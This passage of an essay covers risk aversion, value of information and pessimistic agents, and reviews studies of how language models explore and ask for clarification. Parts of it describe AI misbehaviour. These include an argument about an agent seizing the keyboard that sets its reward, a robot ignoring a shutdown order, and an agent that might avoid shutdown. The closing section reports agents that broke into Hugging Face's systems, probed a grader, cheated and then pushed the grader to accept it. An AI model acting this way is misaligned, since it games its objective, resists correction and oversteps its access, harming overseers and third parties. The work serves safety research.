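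His gamble shows how much depends on where the bound falls. It offers a 99% chance of gaining 10,000,002 and a 1% chance of a huge loss. If the loss is 990 million instead of the billion he printed, the average is 1.98, so an expected-value maximizer prefers the gamble to a sure 1. But the spread is almost 100 million, so an agent that penalizes spread refuses the gamble even if $k$ is only one fifty-millionth.

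A lower bound at any level above 99% gives the gamble a score of −990 million. At 98% the score is 10,000,002, because the good outcome has a 99% probability. The score would be the same if the loss were 10 billion, even though the gamble would then lose 90 million on average. Under Dearnaley's rule, an agent that is unsure about fewer than a hundred things would use such a bound, and would accept the gamble with the 10 billion loss, which an ordinary expected-value maximizer would refuse. So a lower bound can make an agent less cautious when disaster is less likely than the bound's cutoff.

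### Risk aversion as a safety margin

Shah doubted that designers need risk aversion, except perhaps as a safety margin. Dearnaley had claimed that his rule would make an agent behave somewhat like a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better options. Shah thought this might be the only claim that needed risk aversion, and he didn't see how any of the mechanisms would produce it except in a loose sense.

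We can work out what a safety margin is worth by returning to the repeated choice between A and a new option B, where the true prior average is 0. Suppose the designers penalize B by 0.65 times its spread, or 2.25. The table shows the average result when the agent's prior is right and when its prior average is 3 instead of 0.

| Agent's prior average | No penalty | Penalty of 0.65 spreads |
|---|---|---|
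| 0 (correct) | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| 3 (too high) | 0.92 | 1.40 |

The penalty loses 0.24 if the prior is right and gains about 0.47 if it is wrong, so the designers should include it if they think the chance of this error is above about one third. This test favors the penalty, because a penalty of 0.65 cancels this error exactly, and designers who knew the size of the error would correct the prior instead. If the prior average is too low, the penalty does not help.

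Still, the example supports Shah's position. Risk aversion about value makes an agent with correct beliefs do worse, but designers who doubt the agent's beliefs may gain by adding it. A penalty on spread also has an advantage over lowering every prior average by the same amount, because it falls most heavily on the options the agent knows least about, where the prior is most likely to be wrong.

### What risk aversion does to curiosity

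A risk-averse agent with concave utility may be willing to pay more or less for information than a risk-neutral one. Free information never lowers its expected utility, because Good's theorem holds for any utility function. The next table shows the most that an agent would pay to learn C's exact value before choosing between C and A.

| Risk aversion $\rho$ | Choice without information | Most it would pay |
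|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 1.15 |
| 0.05 | C | 1.33 |
| 0.083 | Tie | 1.46 |
| 0.2 | A | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | A | 0.90 |
| 1 | A | 0.59 |

As long as the agent would choose C without the information, the information protects it from C's bad outcomes, and a more risk-averse agent values that protection more. Once its risk aversion exceeds 0.083, the agent would choose A without the information, so it no longer needs protection from C. The information then offers only a chance of doing better than A, which a more risk-averse agent values less. So designers who increase risk aversion to encourage testing can end up discouraging it.

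The penalty on spread can also make the agent refuse free and perfectly reliable information, even though using it could never leave the agent worse off than taking A. If the agent learns C's value and then takes the better option, it gets at least 1, and 2.65 on average. The spread of this result is 2.19, so the plan scores $2.65 - 2.19k$. When $k = 1$, the plan scores only 0.46 and A scores 1, so the agent takes A without learning C's value. This happens whenever $k$ is above about 0.75.

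An agent that uses a strict lower bound or the worst case is indifferent between taking A now and learning C's value first. There is a 44% chance that C is worth less than A, in which case the informed agent takes A and gets 1. The bound on learning first is therefore 1, the same as for A, so the agent won't give up anything for the information.

Dearnaley wants an agent that investigates promising options safely, but his bound doesn't give the agent a reason to. He suggests a second search for options with high average value, which also proposes safe ways to learn about them without acting on them. In his later comment, he describes two separate signals, one for whether to carry out a plan and another for how much priority to give to investigating.

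### When refusing information is part of the theory

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proves a general result about agents that depart from expected utility. Expected-utility maximizers obey a condition called independence. Suppose a woman prefers lottery Q to lottery P, and she can choose between two mixtures that depend on the roll of a die. If the die shows a six, one mixture gives her P and the other gives her Q. Otherwise, both give her a third lottery, R. By independence, she should prefer the mixture with Q, because the mixtures differ only when the die shows a six.

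Now suppose she breaks the condition, so that she prefers Q to P but prefers the mixture with P to the mixture with Q. She can look at the die for free before choosing a mixture. She knows that if she looks and sees a six, she will pick Q, so looking gives her the mixture with Q. She would rather have the mixture with P, which she can still choose if she doesn't look, so she declines. Wakker shows that every violation of independence leads to some choice like this, in which a person turns down free information.

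He assumes that looking changes only what the agent knows, and he admits that his defence of this assumption may seem circular. The agent must also be unable to commit to a plan in advance. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) point out in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* that an agent that sticks to its original plan whatever it learns has no reason to avoid information, although this is true only in a rather trivial way.

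They also give a case that can be worked through. A hundred tickets are equally likely, and the agent must choose between two lotteries.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lottery | \$1,000 | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |
| Risky lottery | \$0 | \$2,000 | \$1,000 |

Many people prefer the safe lottery here but switch to the risky one if tickets 12–100 pay nothing in either lottery. The economist Maurice Allais made this pattern famous. Under expected utility theory, no utility function for money can explain it, because the change affects both lotteries equally.

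The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that allows it. Her agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of getting at least that much. With $r(x) = x$ this is ordinary expected utility. With $r(x) = x^2$, an option's score equals the average of the worse of two independent draws from it. The safe lottery then scores 1,000, and the risky one scores

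$$0.99^2 \times 1{,}000 + 0.10^2 \times 1{,}000 = 990.1 .$$

So the agent picks the safe lottery. If it first learned that its ticket was between 1 and 11, the risky lottery would score $(10/11)^2 \times 2{,}000$, or about 1,653, and the agent would switch. If it learned that its ticket was above 11, its choice wouldn't matter. Asking about the ticket therefore has the same result as taking the risky lottery, and the agent would pay up to \$9.90 to avoid finding out, even though the risky lottery pays \$90 more on average.

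Campbell-Moore and Salow adopt Buchak's 2010 diagnosis that information that could change a choice can also mislead, by leading the agent to an action that turns out worse than its original one. Here the bad case is ticket 1. For an expected-utility maximizer, the possible benefit always outweighs this danger, but for an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, it may not. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if such risk avoidance is rational, then avoiding evidence can sometimes be reasonable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

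An agent that follows Buchak's rule can still value information. The rule gives C a score of about −0.45, so the agent takes A. But the agent would give up as much as 0.54 to learn C's value first, since the result can't be worse than A. Whether such an agent investigates depends on the details of each decision, so its behavior is harder to predict than that of an agent with concave utility.

### Pessimism with a mentor

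*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses the worst-case rule and asks for help when the rule makes every option look bad. The agent has a large collection of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following.

1. It updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule.
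2. It takes the most probable models, one after another, until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the probability. An agent with $\beta = 0.95$ is "95% pessimistic".
3. It finds the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. This worst expected reward is the pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of its mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

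The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Suppose the pessimistic value is 0.4, the sampled mentor would earn 0.7, and the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The agent then hands over the decision with 15% probability. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent asks for help because its own estimates are deliberately low, which makes the mentor look better.

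The main theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before, such as a particular kind of accident. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by an action of its own is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)} .$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$. The proof uses a copy of that model that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The number $c_E$ is the copy's prior probability divided by that of the true model. Observations made before $E$ happens don't change this ratio, because both models predict them equally well. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy remains among the models the agent considers. Any action that brings about $E$ then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks its mentor.

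This result is attractive because nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or even think of it. The agent's collection of models only has to include the gloomy copy. If the mentor would never cause some catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero.

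The agent can do better than it would by imitating the mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5. However high $\beta$ is, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half of the time.

The guarantee requires extreme pessimism, though. Suppose the agent has learned enough from its mentor to give the truth a probability of 0.5 and the gloomy copy a probability a million times smaller. For 99% confidence that the agent won't cause $E$, $\beta$ has to be at least 0.999999995. The agent must then take seriously almost every model it can't exclude, and it will probably depend on its mentor for a long time. Designers also can't calculate $c_E$ for a danger they haven't thought of, so they can't tell whether a given $\beta$ covers it.

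The theorem also applies to good events. If nobody has ever cured a disease, a pessimistic enough agent will leave the first cure to its mentor. The performance results hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter didn't find a practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. They hope that tractable approximations will keep the benefits. They also cite Gaskett, who found in earlier experiments that extreme worst-case learning did more harm than good.

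An informal argument in their appendix shows why a designer might accept these drawbacks. Suppose an operator types in the agent's reward at a keyboard. The number typed has always matched the operator's satisfaction, so the agent can't tell which of the two is its reward. Behaving normally earns 0.6 under both hypotheses. Taking over the keyboard earns 1 if the reward is the number and, say, 0.1 if it is the satisfaction. If the hypotheses are equally likely, taking over earns 0.55 on average, slightly less than behaving normally.

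A corrected agent would still have a reason to try the takeover. If it could go back afterwards, it would lose 0.05 on average from one try but learn which hypothesis was right, and that knowledge would be worth 0.2 in every later period. A pessimistic agent that considers both hypotheses values the takeover at 0.1 and leaves the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter advise readers to take the worrying half of this argument more seriously than the reassuring half, since neither is rigorous.

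### The sign of the uncertainty term

Cohen and Hutter made the pessimistic agent by modifying an optimistic one that Sunehag and Hutter had designed to explore. The optimistic agent assumes the best case among its models, and the pessimistic agent assumes the worst. Similarly, changing the sign of a penalty on spread turns it into a bonus, even if the agent's beliefs stay the same. A penalty of 0.15 times the spread lowers C from 1.5 to 0.98, so the agent takes A. A bonus of 0.15 times the spread raises B from 0.5 to 1.02, so the agent takes B, although a corrected agent would reject it.

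Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, test the negative sign on language models. They start from best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model, trained to judge quality, picks the one it scores highest. As $N$ grows, the chosen answer is more likely to be one the reward model has overrated, which is a simple form of the optimizer's curse.

Yu and colleagues measure how unfamiliar an answer is by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network's prediction error is small on answers like those it was trained on and large on others. Researchers who want an agent to explore use this kind of error as a reward for curiosity. Yu and colleagues instead subtract it from the reward model's score, and call this caution.

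They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 answers per problem. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and also tested it on the harder maths problems in MATH-500 and the non-mathematical problems in BigBench-Hard. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
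| Reward model, at its best $N$ | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, $N = 512$ | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone, $N = 512$ | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward model with penalty, $N = 512$ | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevents most of the decline and raises accuracy at 512 answers by 9.6 percentage points. The paper reports a relative gain of 15.5%, which compares the cautious method at its best $N$ with the ordinary method at 512. On the other two sets, picking the most familiar answer without the reward model did better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. The reward model was evidently too unreliable there for a moderate penalty to compensate.

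Accuracy depends heavily on how unfamiliarity is measured. When Yu and colleagues predicted the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, the best accuracy at 512 answers was only 74.9%. A larger predictor that matched the reward model more closely also did slightly worse, apparently because it predicted unfamiliar answers too well and so did not flag them.

Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, which would make it look unfamiliar. The experiment also can't show whether the penalty works as extra pessimism or as a rough version of the ordinary correction, since shrinkage would also lower the scores of answers the reward model evaluates inaccurately.

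Other researchers add the uncertainty. In online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers repeatedly train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, adjust a language model to score well on it, and have the language model write new pairs of answers for people to compare. The standard method explores only through the randomness in the language model's answers, according to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025). Many newer methods add a bonus for uncertainty to encourage more exploration. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) says the bonus prioritizes actions "whose values are uncertain but potentially high".

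According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), these methods differ in their details but all add an exploration bonus to the training objective. For example, the algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) compares an answer from the current version of the model with one from the previous version. It then re-estimates the rewards from all comparisons so far, adds a bonus that reflects uncertainty, and chooses the next version to do best on the raised estimates.

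The bonus may not always be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that a system can learn efficiently by acting on its plain estimates. In simulations with six possible actions, it compares greedy sampling, which has a bonus weight of zero, with bonus weights of 0.3 and 0.5.

A penalty for uncertainty suits best-of-$N$ sampling, because nobody learns anything from the chosen answer. In online RLHF, people judge each answer and their judgments improve the next version of the model, while a bad answer usually does little harm, so a bonus makes sense. Designers should worry if a system trained with that bonus goes on to choose real plans, because it may keep favoring unfamiliar options after the reason for doing so has gone.

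### Robots that can die while learning

Exploring is sometimes both useful and dangerous. In *When Information is Worth the Risk*, Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that mapped hidden hazards on a 15-by-15 grid. Each robot observed the squares it visited, but a hazard could destroy it, and a new robot would then start from the base. In every comparison, the robots had the same sensors, beliefs and planning method, and differed only in how they scored a path.

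One rule counts only a path's expected information, and another subtracts a penalty of $\eta$ times the probability of losing the robot. Under the second rule, if one path offers both more information and more risk, the robot takes it only while $\eta$ is below the extra information divided by the extra risk. For example, if one path offers 2 units of information with a 40% risk and another offers 1.2 units with a 10% risk, the robot switches to the safer path when $\eta$ is above 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7.

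Srivastava and colleagues also try rules that distort the probability of failure before applying the penalty, using a formula psychologists use to describe human choices. In one version the robot treats a 5% risk as about 9%. The strictest rule in the next table instead forbids any path with a risk above 35%. The figures are averages over runs of 40 deployments, with information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The last column is the first column divided by the second.

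| Rule | Information gained | Robots lost | Robots lost to hazards | Information per robot lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 41.7 | 21.2 | 14.6 | 2.0 |
| Penalty of 2 | 38.9 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Penalty of 2, small risks exaggerated | 18.5 | 11.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| No path above 35% risk | 8.2 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

A plain penalty reduced robot losses to hazards by 45% and the information gathered by only 7%. In a second set of 36,000 runs with more varied hazards, it reduced losses from 12.9 to 7.2 and information from 44.2 to 41.7. The most cautious rules yielded less information per robot lost than no caution, because robots also broke down by chance and the cautious ones learned little before that happened. Under some settings the robots almost stopped exploring, and Srivastava and colleagues left those settings out of their main comparison.

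The penalty here partly corrects the information-only rule's estimate, which counts every observation along a path, including those the robot won't survive to make. In one example, the rule chose a path with eight planned observations and lost the robot after the first. A planner that counted only the observations it could expect to make would avoid some of these paths without any aversion to risk, much as Shah's argument suggests. The experiment also treats a lost robot as replaceable, so it can't show how much caution is right when a failure is irreversible.

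### Caution and the off switch

A cautious agent is sometimes easier to stop. The robot whose proposed action had a mean and a spread of 0.5 slightly preferred acting to asking and then obeying a person who was wrong 10% of the time. But asking removes many of the bad outcomes, so the robot would rather ask if it penalized each option by more than about a third of its spread.

This works because in the off-switch game, being switched off is worth exactly 0 and carries no risk. Suppose instead that a robot controlling a furnace is ordered to stop. It estimates that carrying on is worth −0.5 on average, with a spread of 1, and that shutting down is worth 0 on average, with a spread of 3, because it doesn't know what the furnace will do. An expected-value maximizer shuts down. A more cautious robot that subtracts the spread from each average scores carrying on at −1.5 and shutting down at −3,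 so it ignores the order. A penalty on uncertainty favours whatever the agent understands best, which may well be its own plan.

Caution also doesn't make up for an objective the robot fails to consider. In the example based on Carey's argument, the worst case the robot considers has a value of 0.2, which is still better than stopping, so making it more averse to the bad outcomes it considers wouldn't make it stop.

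Cohen and Hutter's agent comes closer. If nobody has ever disabled its off switch, disabling the switch is an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to do it. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with high probability, such an agent sees no instrumental use in causing an unprecedented event. But if nobody has ever switched the agent off, shutdown is unprecedented too, and the agent may give it a pessimistic value of zero and use familiar methods to avoid it. The agent also decides when to consult its mentor, and consults it less and less often. Its designers would have to add a separate requirement that it accept corrections it didn't ask for.

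## Testing what trained AI systems do

The corrected agent and the pessimistic agent follow decision rules that someone wrote down, but a large language model's habits under uncertainty come from its training. Developers train it to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic graders score highly, without giving it an explicit rule for handling uncertainty. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a model explores, holds back or trusts its first estimate.

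### A test built from the running example

A tester can give the model the choice between A and B, along with the information the agent had: A's exact value, the prior for options like B, and the noisy study's estimate of 2 for B. The tester then varies whether the model can drop B after taking it, whether it can pay for a safe test that reveals B's exact value, and whether one period remains or six.

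The next table gives predictions of the most each agent would pay for the test, based on the earlier calculations rather than on experiments. The pessimistic agent here has the same posterior as the corrected agent but ranks each plan by the total it has a 95% chance of exceeding. The uncorrected agent takes the study at face value, as before.

| Periods left | Can the agent drop B? | Test offered? | Corrected agent | Pessimistic agent | Uncorrected agent |
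|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes no difference | No | A | A | B |
| 1 | Makes no difference | Yes | Tests (1.15), otherwise A | A, pays nothing | Tests (2.29), otherwise B |
| 6 | Yes | No | Tries B | A | Tries B |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Tests (1.65), otherwise tries B | A, pays nothing | Tests (2.29), otherwise tries B |
| 6 | No | No | A | A | B |
| 6 | No | Yes | Tests (6.9), otherwise A | A, pays nothing | Tests (13.8), otherwise B |

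A model that always chose A would match the pessimistic column, but it could instead be greedy, meaning that it corrects its estimates but ignores the value of information. A greedy agent also takes A in every row and pays nothing for the test. To tell the two apart, the tester can remove the option to buy the test, vary the study's estimate, and record the point above which the model takes B.

| Agent | One period left | Six periods left, and the agent can drop B |
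|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 4 | −5.8 |
| Greedy | 4 | 4 |
| Pessimistic | 27 | 27 |
| Uncorrected | 1 | −3.9 |

With one period left, nothing the agent learns from B can help it later, so a high switching point in that case suggests caution. The drop in the switching point between one period left and six measures exploration. Neither a greedy agent nor the pessimistic agent explores, but the pessimistic agent is more cautious.

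A high switching point could also mean that the model doesn't believe the prior it was given, so the tester should ask the model for its own estimate of B. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates belief from attitude in this way, by having models judge how risky a situation is and then decide what to do in simulated drone flights, medical triage and investing. If two models report the same risk but choose differently, they differ in their attitude to risk.

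Psychologists already compare one period with six in people, using the Horizon Task. Participants make four instructed plays on two slot machines, then get either one free choice between them or six. Researchers compare only the first free choice, when participants have the same evidence in both versions. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 1,392 participants. With six choices left, people picked the less familiar machine more often, but they also chose more erratically. A standard model predicted 81% of first choices when one choice was left and 73% when six were, and much more flexible neural networks did not close the gap. Some exploration therefore looks random. A tester needs many repetitions to see whether having more choices left makes a language model favor the unfamiliar option or only makes it less consistent.

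### Exploration in bandit tasks

Most experiments on language models have used multi-armed bandits. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons to choose from over 100 rounds. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. In 5 of 10 runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. An algorithm that always presses the button with the best record so far fails this way 48% of the time. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which adds a bonus to buttons it has tried less, fails 2% of the time.

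The reward totals did not show this. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4's median reward with the basic prompt was higher than UCB's, because the runs that happened to settle on the best button early did very well.

The only combination of model and prompt that explored adequately was GPT-4 with a prompt that included a hint to explore, each button's average so far and a request for step-by-step reasoning. In longer games of 200 rounds, this setup failed 3% of the time, compared with 12% when the prompt gave the raw history instead of the averages. Two other GPT-4 setups failed in the opposite way, by continuing to press all the buttons about equally often.

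Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried and failed to diagnose the problem from single choices. Even UCB picked the least-tried button 46% of the time after a random history and 9% of the time after a history it had produced itself. This difference is a good reason to hold the history fixed and change only the number of rounds left, as the Horizon Task does.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model over 50 rounds. With ten buttons, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones (9 and 27 billion) tried 65%. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried 45%. They seldom tried anything new after about the tenth round.

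The largest Gemma model could describe good exploration without doing it. When asked to write out UCB, compute its values and act on them, it identified the right button in 87% of its written reasoning. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, so it could use information it hadn't sought out itself. Training the smallest model with a reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%, although this rewards exploration directly and isn't based on an estimate of what the information is worth.

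Models may also fail to adjust to the time available. *EconEvals* (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Pro that it had 100 attempts at a purchasing problem, and concluded that not knowing how many attempts it had couldn't be the only reason it explored so little. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, suggest a mechanism for limited exploration, based on a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. In the models they examined, uncertainty affected the choice in early layers, before later layers represented how many new combinations an element might make possible.

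These results can't show whether a model is greedy or cautious. In an ordinary bandit task, pressing an unfamiliar button risks a lower payout, so a model that avoids it may be short-sighted or may dislike the risk.

Two experiments from 2026 remove most of that ambiguity. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) scored models only on the best value they found, so a bad draw wasted one query and did no other harm. In one of three tasks, the model searched a tree in which some branches gave good rewards early and then stalled, while others started low and climbed higher. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum, while a search rule a few lines long reached 94%. With 60 queries, the figures were 77% and 97%. GPT-5 mini did worse with reasoning than without it on all three tasks with 36 queries. Splitting the same budget among several independent runs improved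 the results, although JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this can't help an optimal searcher on these tasks. The scoring rule doesn't exclude caution completely, because a cautious searcher might still prefer small, sure improvements to larger, riskier ones.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ruling out risk aversion. In its task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half of the time. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Samples bring no reward or loss, and the final answer is either right or wrong. With only two outcomes, the best plan is to maximize the chance of being right, however risk-averse the player is.

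The best possible player succeeds 67.8% of the time. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both managed about 61%. Guiomar and colleagues separated the success lost through poor sampling from the success lost through poor use of the samples. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor use of the samples by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Every model lost more through poor sampling than people did. This weakness in gathering information doesn't always come from trying too few things. The best strategy in this task is to keep sampling the button most likely to be the biased one, but GPT-5 without extended reasoning chose what to sample almost regardless of what it had seen.

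Wording can also change the result. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three options either meaningless or suggestive names, and scored each model from 0 (always chose the best option) to 1 (always chose the worst). With meaningless names, Qwen3-32B scored 0.16, about the same as UCB. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", the names acted like a much too narrow prior, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.79, even though the rewards had no noise and trying each option once would have shown which was best. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.27.

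Models also explored more when the rewards were −25, −50 and −75 than when they were 75, 50 and 25, although the gaps between options were the same. A corrected agent might do this too if it had a prior that rewards are usually positive, because an option that gave −25 would then look worse than an untried one. A tester should therefore give the options meaningless names and repeat the test on several reward scales.

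Asking models what they are doing doesn't replace measuring what they do. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. The strength of their stated intention to explore did not correlate with how novel or rare their choices were. The correlation became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

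### Asking before acting

An agent with ambiguous instructions can often test its interpretation easily and safely by asking the user. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents look or ask before doing something they can't undo. In one of its 16 scenarios, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and there may be two reservations under that name. The next table shows how often agents went ahead. Its ranges cover the three newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

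| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When given the number of matching reservations, the newest models always opened the second one and then never cancelled either. Most of the earlier agents could report the number when asked separately, but most of those still cancelled a reservation in at least a quarter of their runs. When nothing indicated a second reservation, even the newest models cancelled. An agent in that case sees the same information whether there is one match or two, so it can't do better without asking every time.

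These experiments also separate seeking information from general caution. When Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to do only what the user's words authorized, the earlier agents went ahead in 9% of the runs with a count, down from 54%. But for most of them the instruction also reduced action by more than 20 percentage points when there was only one match, so much of the effect was a general reluctance to act. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had a more selective effect. The model opened the second reservation over 90% of the time, up from under 10%, and cancelled less than 5% of the time when there were two matches, but still almost always acted when there was one.

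Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of reversibility on 13 of the earlier agents by adding a tool that restored whatever the agent had changed. Agents that had held back now acted more, as an agent that corrects for the optimizer's curse would. However, trying a reversible action is useful only if the agent then learns whether it was a mistake. Of the 12 agents that acted when the search showed a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

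Other studies have mostly found that models ask for clarification too rarely. Zhao and colleagues cite InteractComp, a 2025 benchmark in which search agents rarely asked about ambiguous queries. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it but seldom ask for clarification when they have to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them ask even less, whether or not the question was ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which ten models asked too little, and the problem worsened as conversations grew longer.

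*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise agents' success rate by 15.3 percentage points on tasks where the goal is incomplete or ambiguous. It would help much less with constraint violations.

But asking more questions does not always help. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. They trained a model with two rewards, one for asking only when a query is ambiguous and one for how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports training a model that matched GPT-5's 36.8% success rate on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

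A model can ask at the right moments without calculating what the answer is worth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make that calculation explicit in *Value of Information*. Their method estimates how much an answer would improve the decision, subtracts the burden on the user, and asks only if the result is positive. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four areas, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, want agents to look or ask however unlikely a second match is, so an agent could meet their standard by following a fixed rule.

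A tester would have to vary the burden of asking and the stakes separately to detect whether an agent weighs one against the other. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing details, does part of this by varying how burdensome the agent believes it is to ask. The scoring should also account for agents that deal with ambiguity without asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and carry on, and agents that show no sign of noticing the ambiguity.

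Many models look timid in bandit experiments, where they stay with familiar options, but rash in studies of clarification, where they act on guesses. A pessimistic agent would avoid unfamiliar options, but it would not delete or cancel something on a guess. A greedy agent might do either, because it acts on its current best estimate and ignores what it could learn. Greed therefore fits the older models better than caution does, although few of these studies tested the same models on both kinds of task. The newest models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment are no longer greedy in this way when something prompts them to look.

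### The Hugging Face incident

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents' main motive seems to have been to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

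This resembles information-seeking about an objective. The scorer determined what counted as success, so an agent trying to succeed was like one that is unsure of its reward function and has reason to learn it before choosing a plan. The agents also went to a source other than the people in charge, like the robot that studied records of a person's choices instead of asking the person.

The agents' behaviour doesn't show that they calculated a value of information. Nobody varied what the knowledge was worth to them or what they had to give up for it. Training that rewards high scores could produce a habit of investigating graders without any such calculation, and agents could copy the habit from one another. Their written reasoning can't settle this either, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. The agents also weren't trying to find out what people wanted. According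 to Greenblatt's 2026 summary of the investigation, they found a way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

Researchers could test the explanation by running a controlled version of the evaluation in a sealed environment. Some agents would be given the full scoring rule at the start, and others would be told that every plausible rule favours the same plan. In both cases, further information about the scorer is worth nothing to an expected-value maximizer, so agents that kept investigating it would be acting from habit or from a built-in interest in the scorer.
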